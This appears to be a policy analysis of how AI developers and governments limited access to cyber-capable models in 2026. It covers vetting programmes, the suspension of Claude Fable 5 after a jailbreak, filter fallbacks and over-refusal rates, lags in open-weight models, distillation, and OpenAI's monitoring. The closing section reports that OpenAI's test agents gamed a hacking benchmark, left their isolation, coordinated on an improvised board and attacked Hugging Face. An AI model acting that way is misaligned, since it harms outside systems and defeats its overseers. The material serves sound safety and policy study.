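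Small defenders who want to do the work themselves are worse off. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher has to use Blue, which completed 2% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Some researchers complain that this leaves them weaker than attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI partly addresses this with a partner programme that lets approved security companies build its cyber models into their products and services. A small hospital could then buy the protection without applying for access, if it could afford it.

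In June, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic says it could not widen access because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that could reliably distinguish defence from attack. In the meantime it sold Claude Security, a code-scanning product that runs on its public models. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, many more than the open-source maintainers had patched, because companies were repairing their own code.

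Poorer countries get some of the benefit even without access to the models. Someone in Malawi who updates Firefox gets the same 271 fixes as someone in California. But a tax office that runs software written only for its own country needs someone there to have access to a good model, and the access rules make that less likely. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a physical key. Anthropic named critical infrastructure and US and allied governments as priorities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those that received access. Old, unsupported software is a problem in rich countries too. The United States had more known vulnerable PHP services than any other country.

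Governments outside this group may find it most practical to get access through a supplier. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, notes that the August expansion made the model's abilities available through security companies' products.

Choosing who gets access also gives the AI companies power over their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Launch partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access could help them against competitors that Anthropic left out. Those competitors have no independent body to complain to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell access to Claude, were also partners. These companies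 maintain software that many people depend on, so none of this shows that Anthropic chose badly.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It wrote in April that an independent organisation, with members from the public and private sectors, might eventually be best placed to run such work. OpenAI grants access by application and verification instead of by invitation. This is fairer to people Anthropic doesn't know, but OpenAI still uses its own judgment about how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Its support staff also can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

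### Leaks and misuse by approved users

Every new member makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its access. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%. With 200 it is about 87%, and with thousands it is close to certain. A developer running a wider programme therefore has to assume that some access will leak, and rely on finding and closing leaks quickly. Developers can do this with a hosted model, as Anthropic did when it shut out GTG-1002.

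The PHP case shows how trusted people can leak information by accident. Calif published a video of a working attack the evening before the fix, then deleted it, but copies had already spread. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the software company Chainguard released repaired versions the next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time. Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update promptly. The early release gave attackers a chance to study the repair before most other users could install it. Neither company meant harm, and an identity check would not have stopped either of them.

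OpenAI's verification process has also had a technical fault. After finding it, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals, apologised, and asked them to apply again. It hasn't said whether the fault gave access to anyone who should have been refused. To prevent deliberate misuse by properly approved users, OpenAI relies on monitoring, legal promises and the remaining safeguards, since even Red access doesn't remove every refusal. These measures should be more of a deterrent to an established security company with a reputation to lose than to an individual employee who plans to sell what he finds.

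Vetting users doesn't restrain the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer refusals, was one of the models in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the new model to stay within the limits researchers set, and its preparations included simulating the July attack. OpenAI also requires the model to check in with the company more often during high-risk work, even when it works for approved customers.

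## A government restricts a released model: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest hacking models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode one of those decisions by barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released it to the public. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone.

### What Fable 5's filters do

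Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to members of Project Glasswing without the cyber filters. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. *Behold Mythos!* also lists requests for help building cutting-edge AI among what the filters cover.

At launch, when a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice of the change. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Customers can have Fable 5 refuse flagged requests instead.

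With a fallback, a false positive does less harm, because someone with an innocent question still gets a good answer. That makes it easier for a company to justify a very sensitive filter. But a malicious user whom the filter catches still gets any help Opus 4.8 will give, so the weaker model has to be safe too. Anthropic reports that with the fallback, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests.

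Fallbacks cause more trouble in long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of such tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The filter mistook science questions for cybersecurity or biology ones, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a customer who checks only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. The refusal rate is far above Anthropic's upper limit of 5% for ordinary sessions, probably because the test tasks are longer and more technical.

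After the suspension, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests it wants the filter to block.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction to be safe |
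| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic accepts that much of the second row is ordinary work for security professionals. Fable 5's filter can't detect whether a professional tester has permission, so the tester gets Opus 4.8 instead for the central part of the job.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an export control, which governments normally use to stop sensitive goods and technology from going abroad without a licence. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

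Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for all of them, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
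| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms |

Most of what the public knows about the government's evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the order arrived, says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

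Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down. It described the work as routine and defensive, but its own list of high-risk requests that the filter should block includes writing exploits. The comparison with other models is a better argument, because an attacker gained little by getting the exploit from Fable 5 if Haiku 4.5 could write the same one. An independent repeat of those tests would show whether it could.

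The Amazon finding also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already worked without the cyber filters. Officials may have objected to foreigners having any access to a model this good at hacking, in which case the jailbreak was only part of their reason.

Other details first came from unnamed sources. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* traces the first news of the order's end to a Reuters report citing a person familiar with the decision. Anthropic and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that report within hours, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. These confirmations firmly establish the sequence of events, but not the government's assessment of the danger.

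### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique described in the Amazon report, and says it works more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old safeguards were grounds for a suspension.

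A 99% block rate protects less well against someone who can keep trying. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring matters because 99 blocked attempts from one account should attract attention. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

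The new classifier may have prevented very little harm. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The blogger Alberto, in *Fable is Back*, objects that users have no say in how much caution they have to put up with.

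Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. These promises could improve safety more than the classifier does, because officials could object to a model before customers depended on it.

### Who lost access, and what it cost them

The suspension affected all Fable 5 users, whatever they used it for. Companies that had built the model into their software had to find every place their code called it. National Law Review warns that a company could break such an order indirectly, for instance if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to the restricted model.

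Defenders lost access too, including the Project Glasswing members who had just received Mythos 5. The government let some American organisations regain access after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it for other members, including foreign ones. Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs this delayed. Members may have had other tools, so the number could be small.

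The end of the suspension made little difference to biologists, because Fable 5's filter still sent most of their questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own protein designers' work about tenfold. If outside scientists could get a similar speedup, the filter was slowing their research considerably. Anthropic introduced a narrower filter in August, but it still sent professional research questions to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

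The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day data retention would have exposed its secret questions.

### Should a government be able to switch off a model?

A company that sells a model also decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. In April, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release a model this capable to the public. It released one less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that the release was partly "competitive, plain and simple".

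Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway. A public authority with no revenue at stake might have waited for the institute to finish.

Speed is another reason to give a government this power. Anthropic shut Fable 5 down in a day, and could have acted as quickly if the danger had been grave. Speed matters because victims can't easily undo a cyberattack. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they follow a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

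The June order had none of those protections. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by the time the company had to comply, so Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted the order. Customers had no way to judge whether the danger was real. An export control is also a poor tool for this purpose because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not have worked on its safeguards.

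There was no public standard either. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security, and officials were working on voluntary standards for new models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that no draft was public even by the end of July. Without a standard, other developers could not tell what kind of flaw would get their models suspended.

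Secret evidence and broad discretion would also make it easy for an administration to punish a company it disliked or favour that company's rivals. The public evidence doesn't show that this happened to Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests a wider concern about hacking. Still, officials made their request to OpenAI before a full release, whereas they gave Anthropic an order after one, and outsiders can't tell whether that difference was fair.

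### How serious a failure would have to be

Every filter fails sometimes. Anthropic argues that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to suspend a model, no developer could release a new one. But a company could use the same argument to excuse almost any failure, so a government needs a way to tell small failures from large ones.

In July Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the score is zero regardless of the other factors.

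Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably also score zero. Zero is a sensible score for a single jailbreak, since suspending one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from eight others. But the comparison with other models becomes less reassuring as models improve. If several companies release models that can write dangerous exploits, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing new, even though attackers can now do far more than before. A government would also need to consider how much harm all the available models make possible.

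The scale doesn't specify a score at which a government should act. Full suspension would be reasonable if a jailbreak gave attackers important new abilities, worked across many tasks, and couldn't be fixed quickly. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that exposed Mythos 5's hacking skills might justify suspension. A narrow jailbreak usually wouldn't, unless it exposed something exceptionally dangerous.

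The fallback also makes a smaller intervention possible. The government could have told Anthropic to send anything resembling a security question to Opus 4.8 while they both examined the evidence. Programmers would have had more false positives, but people using Fable 5 for history or finance would hardly have noticed. This would work only if the classifier still recognised most security questions, so it would not stop a universal jailbreak.

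### The Frontier Act

A bill in Congress would set a much higher bar for government restrictions. Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in the House on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would also create a senior Commerce Department post for AI security and require outside audits.

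The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would fall far short of that standard. The bill would protect companies and users from suspensions over minor flaws, but it might also keep officials from acting until it was nearly too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have ways to make companies close gaps earlier. OpenAI's rule for calling the police had a similar problem, since a danger can be real for months before it becomes imminent.

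The AI Kill Switch Act, which two other House members introduced the same day, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Anthropic could already shut down Fable 5, but in June it had no way to cut off some users and keep serving the rest.

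Neither bill had become law by the autumn. In mid-September the Frontier Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. The most disputed part of that package would for three years override state laws on how companies build AI models.

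Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to take over the committee in January. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes that month, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce them. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take.

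## Models anyone can download: where a provider's control ends

Anthropic could shut down Claude Fable 5 in a day because customers had no copies of it. Nobody could do the same to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released four days after the order against Fable 5. Z.ai published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone can download them, and a copy keeps working whatever Z.ai or a government later decides.

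Two other Chinese developers released strong open-weight models in 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and Moonshot released Kimi K3. If these models can do what a closed model refuses to do, blocking someone from the closed model may achieve little.

### What disappears with the provider

Account checks work because the customer needs the provider's computers for every answer. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machine has no account for Z.ai to close. No classifier screens their requests unless they install one, and they decide whether to keep a log. Neither the man who wants to decompile his television's software nor someone breaking into other people's televisions gets a warning about "cyber abuse".

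Before publishing a model, a developer can still train it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can remove those refusals through further training. This is often easy, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but complied when testers repeated the request a few times.

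GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how openly the user stated a harmful purpose. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, reports that the model refused most plainly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten long tasks that involved writing exploits for known flaws. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

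Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can check accounts and keep logs like any other provider. A customer blocked by one host can run the same model on another host or a private server.

Most schemes for governing deployed models depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the computers. Ansari rated the readiness of twenty such mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the records are true and seven for enforcement.

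| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology in use now | 15 | Output filters, rate limits, tracing requests to an account |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Secure hardware that confirms which model produced an answer |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | A mathematical proof of the same thing that keeps the model secret |
| Concept only | 1 | Using the energy each request consumes as a warning sign |

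The fifteen in the top row have a commercial foundation, but they may not withstand an opponent. Ansari also rated all twenty against the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model and serves its answers. None was adequate when the deployer was a highly capable state. A state that runs a model in its own data centre also controls the filter, the log and the off switch, and it can lie about all of them.

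These ratings are largely one researcher's judgment. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The readiness ratings also cover only commercial services, so they don't apply to a copy of GLM-5.2 on a private server.

### How far behind the open models are

An open model undermines a restriction on a closed model only if it can do the same work. Researchers usually express the difference in capability as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well.

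The research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a leading model released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

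AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The warning matters most for biology, because a government can't tell from a hacking test or a general index when an open model will match Mythos 5 at helping a trained scientist make a weapon.

Other estimates of the hacking lag are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months, using 291 tasks. Lyptus also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures imply that the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The groups used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap had grown since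 July.

All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. But the analysis also notes that the private results may overstate the gap, because some testers may have used hosting companies that ran the open models badly.

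The gap may also be widening. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind, and tighter American controls could since have increased this to nine months.

### Does GLM-5.2 equal Mythos?

IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2 as "on par with Anthropic's Mythos in terms of benchmarks". Whether that is true depends on the benchmark, as these percentage scores from CAISI show.

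| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models scored close to 100% in the top two rows, so those tests can show little difference between them. GLM-5.2 was far behind on the hacking tests, which are relevant to Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

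Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% on building exploits in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious result, running its own commands on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best American models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

The open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which is less than four months older, had already completed it. The best closed models complete it in six or seven of ten attempts. Open models may therefore take only a few months to succeed once at something new, but much longer to do it reliably.

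In these tests the evaluators switched off the filters around the American models, which a criminal can't do. With its standard safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol gives almost no help with advanced hacking, so a criminal might get more help from a weaker model without filters. Restrictions on closed models can therefore keep people from using abilities that only those models have, but they do much less to limit what people can already do with open models.

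### What fits into four to seven months

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would restrict Mythos Preview. The table adds different lags to that date.

| Lag | Basis | Similar capability in open release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI's shortest lag for 2026 | Early August 2026 |
| 7 months | AISI's longest lag for 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| 9 months | The wider gap that Tom's Hardware describes | Early January 2027 |
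| 10 months | AISI's longest lag for 2025 | Early February 2027 |

The PHP developers took ten weeks to go from the first report of a flaw to a published fix. At that pace, defenders who started in April would have had to find a similar flaw within about seven weeks to publish a fix four months later, in early August, or within about 20 weeks to publish one seven months later, in early November. Owners would still have to install the fix, which many PHP users were slow to do.

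Project Glasswing's members could repair much of their own code in that time. Organisations with no access to the model could prepare by turning on automatic updates, taking unsupported servers off the public internet and practising how to restore their backups. These steps also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

The lag is an average of past cases, so the next one may be longer or shorter. AISI said it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 arrived near the early end of the window but was still well behind the best closed models.

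Some attacks don't require a model as good as Mythos Preview. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a fix before Mozilla ships it. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders no extra time against this kind of attack. Software makers can reduce the risk by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing the code.

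### Distillation and the ban on Chinese customers

Developers of open models can catch up faster by distilling closed ones, which means sending a strong model many questions and training their own model on its answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling their models without permission, and they use the same monitoring against it as against hackers.

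Anthropic said in February that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single account would hardly stand out, because the average was about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might have. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

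Anthropic also prohibits the use of Claude in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026). A regional ban is simpler to enforce because Anthropic can close an account based on the user's location, without proving what the user does with the answers. But Anthropic first has to find out where the user is, and the fraudulent accounts show how often people hide it. Just Security reports that OpenAI, which has the same difficulty, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic's ban also shuts out users in China who have no interest in copying the model.

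Anthropic has since made the copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. This may be working. A person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship, GLM-5.5. However, an American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later delay is due to the safeguards and how much to the rule.

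Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their models' performance comes from distillation, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable 5's answers to improve Kimi K3. Moonshot attributes the model's performance to changes in its architecture.

The dates suggest that Fable 5 played a limited part. It was on public sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, though it could have used older Claude models for much longer.

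The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, explains why Kimi K3 is good at general tasks but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced attacks, so training data collected from Claude would include few such answers. If this is right, the filters also keep dangerous skills out of models that Anthropic doesn't control.

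GLM-5.2's scores give some reason for doubt. It got about half of Mythos Preview's score at rewriting software in another language, a harmless task that the filters aren't meant to block. On the two hacking tests, it got 37% and 60% of Mythos Preview's score. Perhaps the open models are weaker at all difficult programming, and easy benchmarks don't show it.

Chips may matter more than copied answers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to leaked remarks reported by Transformer. But training on copied answers, known as distillation, could weaken the chip controls by letting Chinese developers build on American models' abilities, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026).

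### Whether delay is worth having

Criminals already use open models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, expects some developers to build in guardrails and others not to, and says "it only takes one bad guy" to get round them. On this view, restrictions on closed models burden honest customers and delay misuse by a few months at most.

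The price of using an open model is no obstacle. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Running a large model privately is harder. Z.ai built its November release, GLM-5.4, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, while a home computer usually has 16 or 32. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. A criminal can rent such chips, but the rental company will have payment records and can cut off access. This obstacle shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

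Attackers also still need skill. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts inside a network that nobody is defending. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had to build their own program to direct Claude.

The argument that filters are futile is therefore strong where an open model already does the job well, because a filter on a closed model then mostly stops people who don't know about the open one or can't set it up. Where the closed model is clearly ahead, a delay of four to seven months is useful if defenders can act in that time, as software makers often can. Protection against a new pathogen may take much longer to develop and distribute, so the same delay could be less useful in biology, where nobody has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones.

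### What people gain from open models

Many people want open models because of the same features that end the provider's control. AISI says users can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. The companies that lost Fable 5 overnight would have valued that reliability. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

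Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The article also includes the counterargument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Open models are becoming competitive for ordinary work as well. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue.

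The supply of strong open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies, which have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

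China's government may go further by restricting exports of advanced AI models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that draft controls published in October cover models that meet certain technical thresholds, including 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, so the rules would favour the kind of hosted access that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The government's direction isn't settled, however. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that in a July speech President Xi Jinping called both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable.

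In the United States, the government's voluntary reviews of advanced models reportedly don't cover open ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only if applied at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Limits on chips can delay the next model but can't recall the copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

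## Monitoring a laboratory's own agents: the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's response

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company still controlled every copy of the models behind them, unlike a developer that has published a model's weights. OpenAI was running the agents internally to test their hacking abilities, and a research model that it never meant to release carried out most of the attack. No customer took part, so measures aimed at customers could not have prevented it, and OpenAI had to notice what its own agents were doing.

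### What OpenAI monitored before July

In March 2026 OpenAI was already using an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor the coding agents its staff used. The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and rated how serious any misbehaviour was, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). It could read the whole conversation, including the agent's commands and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). IT Brief UK reports that people saw only the sessions that looked problematic.

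A review after the session can't undo what the agent did. If an agent uploads a private file, OpenAI may find out half an hour after the session ends. That delay may be acceptable when an employee is working alongside the agent, but is much riskier when agents work unattended for days.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model designed for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when a limited number of staff used the model and that the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it for the user to review. The company then replayed a few of the earlier failures with the new safeguards running and gave some staff access again. It published the post on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

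The company also monitored many of its runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not run these monitors on the hacking tests. It had deliberately removed the safeguards that customers get from those tests, because a filter that blocks hacking would make a model look less capable than it is. This justifies removing the filter but not leaving out a monitor, which can read an agent's reasoning without affecting its score.

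The missing safeguards probably mattered a lot. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use. It found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems outside its task could fall by a factor of more than 100. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and it wrote "could", so the reduction may not always have been that large.

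### How a stuck test became an attack

The hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. Before the attack, there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may have no solution.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They rarely gave up, and many that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and shared what they found on a message board they had improvised inside an internal OpenAI service. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

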